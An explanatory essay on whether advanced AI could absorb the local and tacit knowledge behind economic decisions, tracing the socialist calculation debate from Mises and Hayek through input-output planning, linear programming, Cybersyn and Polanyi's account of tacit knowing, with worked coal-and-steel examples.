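# Can advanced AI absorb local and tacit knowledge? The compute-centric and knowledge-as-process views

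## What do the two views claim, and where does the dispute come from?

For about a century, economists have argued over whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy well. A central planner here means any single authority, human or machine, that allocates resources for a whole economy or organisation. The argument began over socialism and is usually called the socialist calculation debate. AI has reopened it because a machine may be able to hold and process far more information than a planning office ever could. The question now concerns companies as much as states.

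Suppose a woman runs a corner shop. She knows that one old customer comes in on Fridays for peppermint ice cream, and that the wholesaler's lorry goes back half empty on Tuesdays, so a late order costs almost nothing to carry. When a regular asks to pay next week, she can usually tell whether he will. A farmer sells her eggs below the supermarket's price and has asked her to keep it quiet. She has also begun to wonder whether people on the street would buy hot lunches, which nobody has tried to sell there. Then a retail chain buys the shop and hands her decisions to a very capable AI system that has access to the till, the cameras and the suppliers' data.

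Some people expect the system to do worse than her for a few months and then better. They reason that everything she knows came from seeing, hearing and trying things, which the system can do on ten thousand streets at once. They hold the compute-centric view that enough computation, data and better algorithms let an AI system acquire whatever knowledge a task needs.

Others expect it to order ice cream very well but to go wrong elsewhere. They argue that she produced much of the knowledge that made her good at the job by giving credit to one man and refusing another, haggling with the farmer, and putting things in the window to see who stopped. A newcomer could not have found that knowledge already there in the shop. The knowledge-as-process view holds that people produce much useful knowledge, and keep it current, by acting and dealing with one another, so nobody can gather it as a finished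 stock.

The first year's sales might not separate the two. A better test comes when the street changes, say because a bus stop moves and different people start walking past. If the compute-centric view is right, the cameras and the till pick up the change within days, sooner than she would have. If the other view is right, the old records describe customers who have gone, and somebody has to start dealing with the new ones before there is anything to record. (If the system does that dealing itself, by running small trials on the new customers, it is not obvious which side has won.)

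### Who holds something like each view

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case near the compute-centric end in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They suppose that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at a scale that changes the whole economy. (Their own wording is "all" rather than "nearly all".) They argue that such AI would codify much of the knowledge that now stays with individuals, which means turning it into a form that someone else can store, copy and use. The weights of a trained model, the numbers that training adjusts, count as such a form.

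They describe three routes. First, AI makes written records easier to search and use. Second, it extracts skills from recordings of people at work, such as driving data, transcripts and experts' eye movements. Third, it finds patterns that no person could have listed, as in predicting protein structures or spotting fraud. The third route matters for the strong form of the view because the centre could gain knowledge that nobody on the spot ever had. Knowledge becomes what they call alienable, meaning that its holder can part with it and somebody else can own it. They ask who should then hold decision rights, the authority to decide how to use an asset.

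Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also use the example of a shopkeeper. She might once have known more than a distant executive about half-filled lorries, spare stock and a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, and they argue that machine learning on Walmart's detailed sales data can now reverse her advantage. That is plausible, but she could have written down each of these facts, so the example gives little support to the harder claim about skills, which rests on their second route.

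Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who both expect AI to bring explosive economic growth, gave further reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A human worker observes and thinks in the same place, but Besiroglu said AI could separate the two, with sensors everywhere and the thinking done centrally on better models. He added that today's chief executives have brains at most slightly bigger than those of their staff, whereas a planning model could be orders of magnitude larger than the models that carry out the plan.

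The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won’t fix central planning* argues against the idea and quotes other statements of it. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow, because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". The Institute also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, as arguing that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans", as no person or group could. This is about as strong as a claim about absorbing knowledge can be, but it concerns what a system could contain. Taken alone, it does not commit Mowshowitz to letting one run the economy.

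The Cosmos Institute counters that an entrepreneur who tries something new creates the knowledge of whether it works, by succeeding or failing. Before the attempt, there is no such fact for even a better algorithm to find. People's wants also change as they trade, so the economy keeps changing while a planner tries to model it. Boettke and Candela (2023) emphasize ownership, arguing that the knowledge planners need is specific to a context and emerges only when people exchange property rights. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) borrows Boettke's distinction between information, the stock of what people already know, and knowledge, the flow of what they are newly finding out, and argues that AI gets at only the stock.

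This view has supporters in the AI industry. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting", and as belonging privately to the people who had gained it through their work. The company thought that anyone collecting this knowledge for a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as earlier central planners. Cafe Hayek (2026), an economics blog, reproduced the statement from the *Wall Street Journal* and added one of the strongest versions of the position, that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

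Few people hold either view in pure form. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation. Erdil helped list reasons why planning might work better after advanced AI, but guessed that it would probably still not be optimal, and said he did not think anyone had worked the question through in detail. The Cosmos Institute grants that language models already concentrate theoretical knowledge very well, and that self-driving cars have mastered a skill that once looked impossible to teach by instruction. Davidson grants that AI can relieve some limits on how much information a decision-maker can handle. In the informal notes *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, Minton leaves open whether the answer varies by field, so that AI might allocate commodities well but fail at frontier innovation. Most of the disagreement is about how much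 of the knowledge that matters is out of reach, and how much damage a planner does by going ahead without it.

### Tin, from 1920 to 1945

The debate began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published an attack on socialist planning. He argued that without markets for capital goods (the materials, machines and buildings used to make other things), there are no prices with which to compare ways of producing. This is known as the calculation problem.

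Suppose a factory can make a batch of cans with 10 kilograms of tin and 50 hours of machine time, or with 4 kilograms of tin and 120 hours. An engineer cannot tell from these quantities which method is cheaper, because the first saves machine time and the second saves tin. If tin is £10 a kilogram and machine time is £1 an hour, the first method costs £150 and the second £160, so the manager can choose the first. Under socialism as Mises understood it, the state owns the tin and the machines. Nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and the planner faces an enormous number of such choices without a way to compare total costs. The planner may know both recipes perfectly and still have this problem, so Mises's objection does not appear to be about ignorance.

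Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two economists sympathetic to socialism, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could announce the missing prices itself and correct them by trial and error. Managers of state factories would treat these prices as a private firm treats market prices, choosing the cheapest method and expanding output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. If stocks of tin ran short at £10, the board would try £11, then £12. Once the price passed about £11.67, the can factory would find the second method cheaper and cut its use of tin from 10 kilograms a batch to 4. If stocks piled up, the board would lower the price.

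The board in this scheme never has to learn how anyone makes cans. Lange and Lerner centralised the setting of prices and left a good deal of knowledge with the managers, so a system that absorbed the shopkeeper's judgement would go much further than they proposed. (Lange himself, in the 1960s, thought that an electronic computer could take over the market's sums.)

Hayek answered in a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, allocating resources would be a matter of logic. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) cites a similar remark by Boettke and Candela, that assuming perfect knowledge and static conditions solves the problem by hypothesis. But Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is never available as a whole to one mind, a claim known as the knowledge problem.

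Hayek meant what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might well command the best scientific knowledge of the day. His examples of local knowledge were the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig update the steamer to a lorry) and the estate agent who knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. He wanted decisions left to people like these, each of them a "man on the spot".

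Hayek also saw that the man on the spot cannot decide well from knowledge of his own surroundings alone, because he has to fit his plans to everyone else's. In Hayek's illustration, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Suppose this raises the price in the example above from £10 to £15. The first method of making cans now costs £200 and the second £180, so the factory switches to the second and frees tin for others. Its manager need not know whether a mine closed or another industry started using tin. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) discusses a series of papers from the 1970s and 1980s in which economists made precise the sense in which markets require less information from each participant.

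Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read Hayek as saying that nobody can gather, codify and transfer local knowledge in real time, an obstacle that better technology might remove. The Cosmos Institute calls it "dangerously wrong" to read him as making a simple point about transmission, since he also held that much of the knowledge does not exist until competition generates it. The 1945 essay supports the first reading more than the Institute allows, because the shipper and the estate agent in it know things that are already true. The second reading has stronger support in Hayek's later description of competition as a discovery procedure, a way of finding out facts that nobody would otherwise know. Acemoglu (2023) finds both ideas in the 1945 essay, which he summarizes as saying that the market is better at discovering, or even producing, new signals.

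People also confuse Hayek's problem with Mises's. Murphy, in *Can AI Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, complains that even economists of the Austrian school, to which both men belonged, sometimes do this. Gmeiner (2020) recounts a 1994 disagreement between two economists. Leland Yeager held that prices help people to calculate, and that a planned economy would be possible if someone could centralise the knowledge behind them. Joseph Salerno answered that without private property people cannot act freely, so no central allocation would match what a free market produces. If Salerno is right, an AI system that had absorbed everything people know would still not reproduce the market's result, though showing that its own result would be worse takes a separate argument.

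Mises did not fully separate the two problems either. Davidson quotes a 1922 passage in which Mises says that no single man, even the greatest genius ever born, has the intellect to weigh all the alternative methods of production without the help of calculation. Davidson takes this as a claim about the limits of human thinking. If so, it is the part of Mises's case most vulnerable to a very large machine, and the part about ownership would remain.

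### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

Local knowledge is what someone knows about particular circumstances of time and place, such as a half-empty lorry or a customer's habits. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Many writers on both sides do not distinguish between the two, perhaps because the same people, such as shopkeepers, have plenty of both.

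Knowledge can be local without being tacit, and tacit without being local. The fact that a lorry is half empty is local, but it can be reported in one short sentence. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that a planner would need everything from the location of raw materials to people's know-how and personal acquaintances, and includes the money that a woman called Sarah has in her bank account. Sarah's balance is local knowledge too, but it is already stored in a database as a number. Riding a bicycle is a tacit skill, since huge numbers of people can do it but hardly any can explain how they stay upright. It is not local, because the skill is much the same everywhere.

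Some judgement, such as the shopkeeper's feeling about who will pay next week, is both local and tacit. The Cosmos Institute imagines a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a local business owner asks for more time on his loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if asked.

A central system would lack something different for each kind of knowledge. For a local fact, it lacks a connection, such as a sensor on the lorry or a feed from the bank. For a common skill, it lacks an explanation but has many people to watch. It has the least to learn from when judgement is both local and tacit, because nobody can explain the judgement and there may be only one person to learn it from.

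Davidson relies on the economist Lynne Kiesling, who uses the broader term "contextual knowledge" for tacit knowledge, knowledge that people simply haven't stated, and knowledge that exists only within a particular action or transaction. Davidson concludes that AI cannot solve the contextual knowledge problem. That conclusion may not hold for all three kinds, because people could supply some of the unstated knowledge if asked.

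### Four reasons why knowledge might stay where it is

Knowledge may not reach the centre because there is too much of it, its holder cannot express it, it does not exist yet, or its holder has reasons not to disclose it. The Thinking Machines sentence combines several of these obstacles. They need separate treatment because progress on one may not help with another. Self-driving cars, for example, are evidence about skills that people cannot put into words, but not about knowledge that a farmer chooses to keep secret.

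More computation helps most directly with the amount of local knowledge. The details of every lorry, shelf and regular customer on every street change by the hour, and a planning office in 1945 could not have handled them all. Hayek argued that such knowledge could not reach a central authority in statistical form, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality. A system that reads the raw records does not have to lump them together. But Besiroglu pointed out that the amount of detail to process grows along with computing capacity, because a richer economy is more complicated. Patel's example was that Apple, with its present computers, could perhaps plan the economy of ancient Uruk but not today's world economy. Nobody has tested whether Apple could plan Uruk's economy, but the example shows why comparing modern computers with the planning problems of the past settles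 little.

Computation can help with knowledge that people cannot put into words only if there are records to learn from. The shopkeeper cannot say how she knows who will pay, but if someone has filmed the customers, or at least logged who paid, a model may find a pattern that nobody has described. The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody chose what to record, perhaps the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake, and that this choice already draws on the judgement the planner hoped to copy. The objection holds for any given dataset, but less clearly for every possible one, because there is less need to choose as cameras and storage get cheaper.

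In the hot lunch example, the knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody, including the shopkeeper, knows whether the street would buy hot lunches at £6, so the answer is neither hidden nor hard to put into words. More computation can improve a forecast based on other streets, and that forecast may be good enough to act on, but finding out requires somebody to cook some lunches and put them on sale. How much this matters depends on how inaccurate such forecasts are and how cheaply a planner can run trials, and the two sides would estimate both very differently.

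People also withhold knowledge they could easily state. The shopkeeper doesn't disclose what she pays for eggs because she would lose her discount and the supermarket would ask the farmer for the same price. An AI system might infer the price from her margins, but its abilities may also make her more guarded. She gives away more by talking to a system that can do more with what she says, and once it can copy her judgement, the chain has little reason to keep her on. Erdil observed that a firm can shape the preferences of its AI systems in a way that it cannot shape those of its workers. That might produce systems that report everything they know to head office, but the farmer would still have reasons to keep his prices private.

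## Is planning an economy mainly a matter of computation?

Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Mining a unit of coal uses 0.2 units of coal and 0.4 units of steel. Making a unit of steel uses 0.3 units of coal and 0.1 units of steel. People outside the two industries want a total of 60 units of coal and 30 units of steel. A planner who ordered only those amounts would leave them short, because the mine and the steelworks would use some of the coal and steel themselves. She needs to know how much of each to order to cover both uses.

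In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief worked out a general method for such sums, which economists call input-output analysis. It rests on one equation:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of total outputs and d is final demand, the list of what people outside the industries want. A is a table of input coefficients, each giving the amount of one good that an industry uses up to make one unit of its product. Ax is therefore everything that the industries use up along the way. For coal and steel the equation becomes:

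- coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 60
- steel = 0.4 × coal + 0.1 × steel + 30

The answer is 105 units of coal and 80 of steel. The industries use up 21 + 24 = 45 units of coal, leaving 60, and 42 + 8 = 50 units of steel, leaving 30.

A person can solve this on paper for two goods, and for millions a computer can start from a guess and improve it. Suppose it first orders 60 and 30 of the two goods. Adding the inputs needed to make those amounts raises the order to 81 and 57. Making 81 and 57 takes more inputs, which raises the order to about 93 and 68. In this example the remaining error roughly halves each round, so twenty rounds cut it to about a millionth of its original size.

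Now suppose the steelworks has a worn furnace and really uses 0.4 units of coal for each unit of steel, and only a foreman knows this. The planner still has 0.3 in her table, so she orders 105 units of coal and 80 of steel as before. The industries now use 21 + 32 = 53 units of coal, which leaves 52 for everyone else instead of 60. Her arithmetic was correct, but she needed to order about 118 units of coal and 86 of steel to deliver what people wanted, and she could not have worked that out from the old table with any amount of computing.

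She would eventually find out that something was wrong, because 8 units of coal would be missing. On its own, the shortage could equally mean that the steelworks uses 0.4 units instead of 0.3 or that the mine uses about 0.28 instead of 0.2. In this example, wrongly blaming the mine would do little harm to the next plan, because she would order about 119 and 86, almost the same as the correct order. The mistake would matter more if she had the money to repair only one plant and spent it on the mine.

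Leontief's equation also leaves out time. As *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) points out, the traditional model puts all production in a single period, so the steel that supports a mine and the coal used to make that steel appear in the same period. Planners who used such models worked with broad sectors and recalculated at most once a year.

### Lange's second thoughts

Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations needed to find the prices at which supply matches demand. Lange's scheme of the 1930s avoided the equations by having a planning board adjust prices in response to shortages and surpluses. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange said that he would no longer need the scheme, because with an electronic computer "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second".

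He thought of the market as a computer too, but a poor, pre-electronic one. It corrects prices slowly and can overshoot in both directions (he counted the business cycle as an example), and every correction makes some people richer and others poorer. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who has defended planning for decades, agreed. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* he called the market "a rather slow computer", because each step of its calculation requires factories to change what they produce. A step may take months or years, and by then resources and demand have changed.

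Elsewhere in his essay, however, Lange accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and would have to be left to the market. He wanted to keep shops and consumer prices, and said that market events would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He had higher hopes for using computers to plan long-term investment, which he thought the market had never handled well. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a big investment changes. For example, nobody wanted television sets until there was a television industry. A computer could instead calculate future shadow prices, which measure how much a plan would gain from one more unit of a scarce resource. Lange did not discuss how the planners would get the equations.

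### Seventeen minutes

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, tried to show that a computer could balance a plan in full detail. They took an estimate of 10 million distinct products in the Soviet economy and a supercomputer of the mid-1980s that carried out 200 million instructions a second. The running time depends almost entirely on the method:

| Method | Steps grow in proportion to | Running time |
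|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | n³ | about 1.5 million years |
| Twenty rounds of improving a guess | n² | about 3 years |
| The same, skipping empty entries in the table | n × 100 | about 17 minutes |

The calculation in the last row is feasible because the input-output table is nearly all zeros. A given product might need only 100 of the 10 million products as direct inputs, and the computer can ignore the rest. The first Soviet input-output model, built in 1960, distinguished 157 products.

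The same table supplies a unit of account, which is how Cottrell and Cockshott answer Mises. Suppose a unit of coal and a unit of steel each take one hour of direct labour. Counting the labour inside the inputs as well, coal costs about 2.17 hours and steel about 1.83. A planner can then compare two ways of making something by adding up hours instead of pounds. (The foreman's furnace spoils this too, since steel really costs about 2.14 hours.)

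Labour hours do not measure what people want, so Cottrell and Cockshott keep something close to a market for consumer goods. Workers receive certificates for the hours they have worked and spend them on goods, while a marketing authority adjusts prices until the goods sell. If coal that took 2.17 hours to produce sells for 2.6 hours, and most other goods sell for about the hours they took to produce, the next plan calls for more coal. This is Lange's trial-and-error method applied only to consumer goods, and it can adjust only as fast as people buy things.

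The seventeen minutes also exclude the time needed to gather data, as Cottrell and Cockshott admit. For that they refer to an earlier proposal for a spreadsheet in every enterprise, a system of product codes and a national teletext network. Dapprich and Cockshott (2023), in *Input-output planning and information*, argue again that a planning agency could obtain the data, and add that it could adjust its targets to observed or predicted demand. Cockshott (1996), in an email titled *Hayek and planning*, claimed that a planned system would have to transmit substantially less information than a market does. He may be right about the volume, but the volume doesn't depend on whether the data are correct. People who tried this work in the Soviet Union had trouble with incorrect data. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post, mentions a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning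 data and only 10% on modelling.

### Choosing a plan is harder than balancing one

The seventeen-minute calculation solves a narrower problem than planning an economy. It takes as given how much of each good people should get, and it assumes there is exactly one way to produce each good. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) made this objection to an earlier paper of Cockshott's that does the same kind of calculation. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up the resources for a plan was the hard part.

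The can factory described earlier had two recipes, one that used a lot of tin and one that used a lot of machine time. A Leontief table can include only one of them. Cottrell and Cockshott could reply that the planner should pick whichever takes less labour, which works if labour is the only scarce input. When tin and existing machines are also scarce, the better recipe depends on how every other industry is using them.

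Linear programming includes the choice of recipe in the calculation. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed it to solve real industrial problems of this sort. The planner looks for the list of outputs y that maximizes total value, v·y, while keeping the required inputs, Cy, within her resources. She must supply the values v, the table of recipes C and the list of resources.

Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) explains how the cost of this search grows. With n quantities to choose and m constraints, the best guarantee then available was a number of steps proportional to

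(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m and n grow together, the cost rises roughly as n to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012 a good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. The economist Alec Nove had put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million, which such a program could handle if each product needed only one variable. But a plan that covers transport has to list the same product separately for each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With only a thousand places, 12 million products become 12 billion variables, and the solving time rises from one second to about a thousand years. The planners would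 not save any time by announcing prices and leaving the quantities to firms, because as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan.

That estimate is now out of date. Shalizi's formula applies to interior-point methods, and *D-PDLP* (2026) explains that these are hard to spread over many machines because they have to break down a very large table one step after another. Newer methods mostly multiply a sparse table by a list repeatedly, which suits graphics processors. *PDLP* (2025) describes one of these methods and a set of eleven test problems with up to 6.3 billion non-zero entries, only three of which the older simplex method could solve in six days. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving problems with up to 13.6 billion variables, about the size that Shalizi estimated in 2012 would take a thousand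 years.

There are reasons not to read too much into this. The newer methods accept rougher answers than the older ones, though this would hardly matter for planning. The largest problem was also very sparse, with about three entries per variable, whereas Cottrell and Cockshott allowed a hundred inputs per product. A planner could also want more detail, and listing 12 million products by day as well as by place would give her more than 4 trillion variables a year. Still, Shalizi himself wrote that the difficulties were about scale and not principle, and his argument about scale has been getting weaker.

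Shalizi also considered dividing the economy into pieces, with one processor for each. The calculation is much faster if each processor ignores most of its effects on the others, but then each processor looks much like a firm, and the mismatches between them look like the disorder of a market. The processors can't ignore one another entirely, since every industry draws on the same workers. The engineers behind the 2026 result ran into a similar problem, because communication between processors could cancel the gain from adding more of them. They partly solved this by leaving out any processor that held no entries for the constraint in question.

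### Lumpy goods and wrong numbers

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth towel costs as much to make as the first. A planner can also handle cases where each additional towel costs more than the last, because any mixture of two workable plans is then workable too. In Shalizi's example, an economy that can make either 10,000 nappies and 2,000 towels or 2,000 nappies and 10,000 towels can also make 6,000 of each. Interior-point methods can solve such problems with somewhat more computation than linear ones need.

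Planning is much harder when average costs fall as output grows. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, a runway and most of its fuel however few people are on board, and the planner cannot schedule half a flight. Steel mills and software also have large fixed costs. The planner therefore faces many yes-or-no choices. Fifty possible factories, each either built or not, allow about a thousand trillion combinations, and no known general method is both quick and certain to find the best one.

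A market would not necessarily find the ideal allocation either. Shalizi points out that the theorems on market efficiency fail when there are fixed costs, which lead to monopolies and to outcomes that depend on what happened first. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) argues that the efficiency of an ideal allocation has no bearing on real situations if reaching it would take an impossible amount of computing or communication. A planner who settles for a decent plan may therefore do no worse than a market that has settled on a decent outcome. Computer programs often find decent answers to yes-or-no problems, though they are not guaranteed to.

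If errors in the data are random and unbiased, the planner can look for a plan that does well on average. However, the plan that is best on paper is fragile because it operates at its limits, with no spare capacity where capacity is scarce. To find a safer plan, Byambadash, Lkhagvasuren and Rentsen (2026), in *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach*, let GDP fall slightly below its maximum and allowed small gaps between supply and demand, assuming that stocks would absorb them. They then found the plan furthest from every limit. With Mongolia's official tables, this plan kept 99.73% of the maximum GDP. In a simulation, it remained feasible when all outputs and final demands deviated by up to 0.30% at once.

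So a margin for error requires very little sacrifice, at least in Mongolia, but this margin is small. The foreman's furnace cut the coal left for final users by 13%. His error is also in the recipe, whereas Byambadash and colleagues tested departures from the plan. Some errors are not random, since managers have reasons to lie to planners, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for that.

The planner also has to specify what she is maximising, which includes deciding how many nappies a cotton bed sheet is worth. A firm can compare what each would earn, but a planner for the whole economy sets the prices herself, so she cannot use them to find the answer. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, perhaps three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would then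 fill in millions of details, and their choices would also express preferences. In Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme, buyers show which consumer goods they value through their purchases in shops, which solves part of the problem. Cottrell and Cockshott reasonably leave it to democratic politics to decide how much to spend on a new railway instead of on this year's consumption, so the computer would get that number from a vote.

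### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies, each with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The main comparison, which the paper calls training, used ten economies, and a further test used five more. Fernández Salguero varied the economies by adding shocks such as surges in demand or cuts in capacity.

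The planner receives a final demand figure with an error of about 3%, corrects the figure with local information and solves Leontief's equation. It then orders output up to the limits of capacity, with essential industries first. In the ordinary market, the program assigns each firm to an industry. Over ten rounds, firms produce more when they expect a better margin, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. The paper's "meta-market" works the same way, but with smoother prices and a larger reserve supply. A separate routine then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and administrative cost, under 25 sets of weights, so a lower score is better.

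| Mean loss | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every set of weights. A search for shocks that would reverse the result found none, although it tried only eighteen steps for each type of economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, unmet demand in essential industries averaged 8% under the planner, 78% in the ordinary market and 67% in the meta-market.

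Fernández Salguero does not think these figures describe planning and markets in general, and spends much of the paper explaining why. The main reason is that only the planner uses the production matrix, A. Firms in the two markets never have to buy coal to make steel, so they work in a different physical economy from the planner's. That should help them in some ways, but it also means they can't respond to shortages further up the supply chain.

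Some industries also have no firms. If a program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 industries, about 59 industries will get none, and in the economy he checked the number was 61. In a real market, somebody would move into an industry that had customers and no sellers, but here no firm can enter, whatever the price. The only supply in those industries comes from fixed allowances for informal production and reserves.

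He also points out that the program sets the planner's rights violations at zero, while the scoring counts such violations as a loss. The planner serves essential industries first, which closely matches something the scoring rewards, and the markets have no such rule. Most of the further economies come from the same families as the first ten. Several checks that the software reports as passed are written into the code as true.

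The planner's information is the part most relevant to Hayek. The planner receives the true table and an average of the hidden local information, so in the coal and steel example it would have had the foreman's 0.4 from the start. Even if it hadn't, the scoring would have hidden the consequences, because it compares the planner's total output with final demand and ignores what industries use up. Scored this way, the coal planner delivers 105 units to people who wanted 60, and the score leaves out the missing 8.

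Fernández Salguero's simulation still supports a modest result about arithmetic. The whole program ran in a few seconds, and balancing 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second. He concludes that for static problems of this kind, the size of the matrix is not the main obstacle. The simulation cannot show whether a planner who had to find out the coefficients would still have won.

### Glushkov's network and Cybersyn

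The two best-known attempts to plan an economy by computer provide very little evidence, though real attempts could in principle provide more than a simulation. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for running the economy, and the Cosmos Institute reports that the CIA was alarmed enough to set up a taskforce. The proposed budget was more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities balked at the price and never built it.

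A character in Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, in a passage Shalizi quotes, recalls a paper that calculated that the best machine of the time would need about a hundred million years to run Glushkov's scheme. That is fiction. According to the Cosmos Institute, the real scheme ended because it was refused funding, which doesn't show whether the network would have worked.

Chile got further with less in Project Cybersyn, which began in 1971 under the socialist president Salvador Allende and was designed by the British management theorist Stafford Beer. State factories sent production figures to the capital by telex, and a computer program checked them for anything unusual. People then decided what to do, and a problem moved up a level only if the level below had not dealt with it. The team got the telex links working and built a prototype control room. In October 1972 the government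 used the links to keep supplies moving during a strike by lorry owners. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* introduces Chile's Cybersyn system with Lange's line about the electronic computer. Cybersyn detected problems and relayed messages, but left much of the decision-making to people in the factories. Unlike the computer Lange described, it did not solve equations for the prices or outputs of a whole economy. It is therefore poor evidence for or against central planning. Even its value as a test of monitoring is limited, because it lasted about two years, during high inflation and a political crisis, and nobody can separate its effects from everything else that was happening.

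### What faster machines change

Lange thought that planners had lacked speed, whereas Jack Ma's prediction that the planned economy would grow relies on data. A marketplace such as Alibaba records what people order, at what price and in which town, so it could fill in final demand far better than a Soviet ministry could. Its data would reveal much less about the table of recipes. An order for coal does not show how worn the furnace is, although a meter on the furnace might. Ma's data also come from buyers and sellers who respond to market prices, and a planner who abolished those prices would lose part of what made the data useful. Walmart and Amazon, which some Marxist economists see as planned economies according to the Cosmos Institute, also plan with prices from the markets around them.

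Lynne Kiesling would say that Ma has confused data with knowledge. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, she distinguishes computation from economic calculation, by which she means judging what people give up when they use a thing one way instead of another. That judgement depends on what people care about, so she concludes that AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input. The coal and steel example partly supports her, because somebody had to supply the 60 and the 30. But Cottrell and Cockshott's planner also has human input, from shoppers. Kiesling's argument is weaker against a machine that keeps asking people what they want and watching what they buy than against one that consults nobody.

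Cottrell and Cockshott report that Don Lavoie, an economist of the Austrian school, criticised Hayek for mentioning thousands of equations, because it suggested that better computers might have some bearing on the dispute. Lavoie thought the real problem was that nobody could set up the equations in the first place. He was right that faster computers can't provide missing coefficients. But the number of equations is now almost no obstacle to balancing a plan, and it is becoming less of an obstacle to choosing among plans, except where there are many yes-or-no decisions.

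But speed matters more than Lavoie allowed, because it affects how long a mistake lasts. A planner who recalculates once a year may leave people short of coal all winter. One who can rebalance 10 million products in minutes can do so whenever a stockpile runs low, and correct the order without ever hearing about the furnace. But she will correct only the mistakes that show up as shortages or surpluses. Suppose the foreman has an idea for making steel with 0.25 units of coal instead of 0.3, and nobody has asked him to try it. The plan still balances and the stockpiles stay where they should be, so she can't tell from her figures that the steelworks is wasting coal.

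## Can a machine learn what people cannot put into words?

The foreman at the steelworks could have told the planner his coal figure if she had asked. He might find it harder to explain how he can tell from the look of the flame and the noise of the blast that the furnace is about to go wrong. If he cannot explain this, asking him for more reports will not add that knowledge to her table. Supporters of the compute-centric view answer that he doesn't have to explain it, because a machine can learn from what he does.

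Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, had been working on knowledge of this sort for about twenty years by the mid-1960s. One of his examples was balancing on a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side stays up by steering to that side, and Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule for how sharply:

r ∝ v² / a

Here r is the radius of the curve, v is the speed and a is the angle by which the bicycle is off balance. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius the rider needs, and doubling the angle halves it. Polanyi thought that a beginner who memorized this rule would still fall off.

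Polanyi explained this by how we direct our attention. When someone first uses a stick to feel his way in the dark, he notices it jerking against his palm. With practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching the kerb. He still relies on the jerks, but he attends from them to the kerb. Polanyi called the awareness of the jerks subsidiary and the awareness of the kerb focal, and he found the same structure in every skill. We recognise a friend by attending from his features to his face, and usually cannot say which features we relied on.

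Focusing on the clues themselves does not help much. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing. Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a word becomes a meaningless sound if you say it twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue. Nobody can feel some other clues at all, such as the contraction of the eye muscles.

This makes interviews a poor way to collect a skill, but someone else might still find the clues. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skill down into separate movements, can identify some of these clues and help with training. He thought such studies would always be incomplete, because a pupil who has learned every movement must still find the knack of putting them together.

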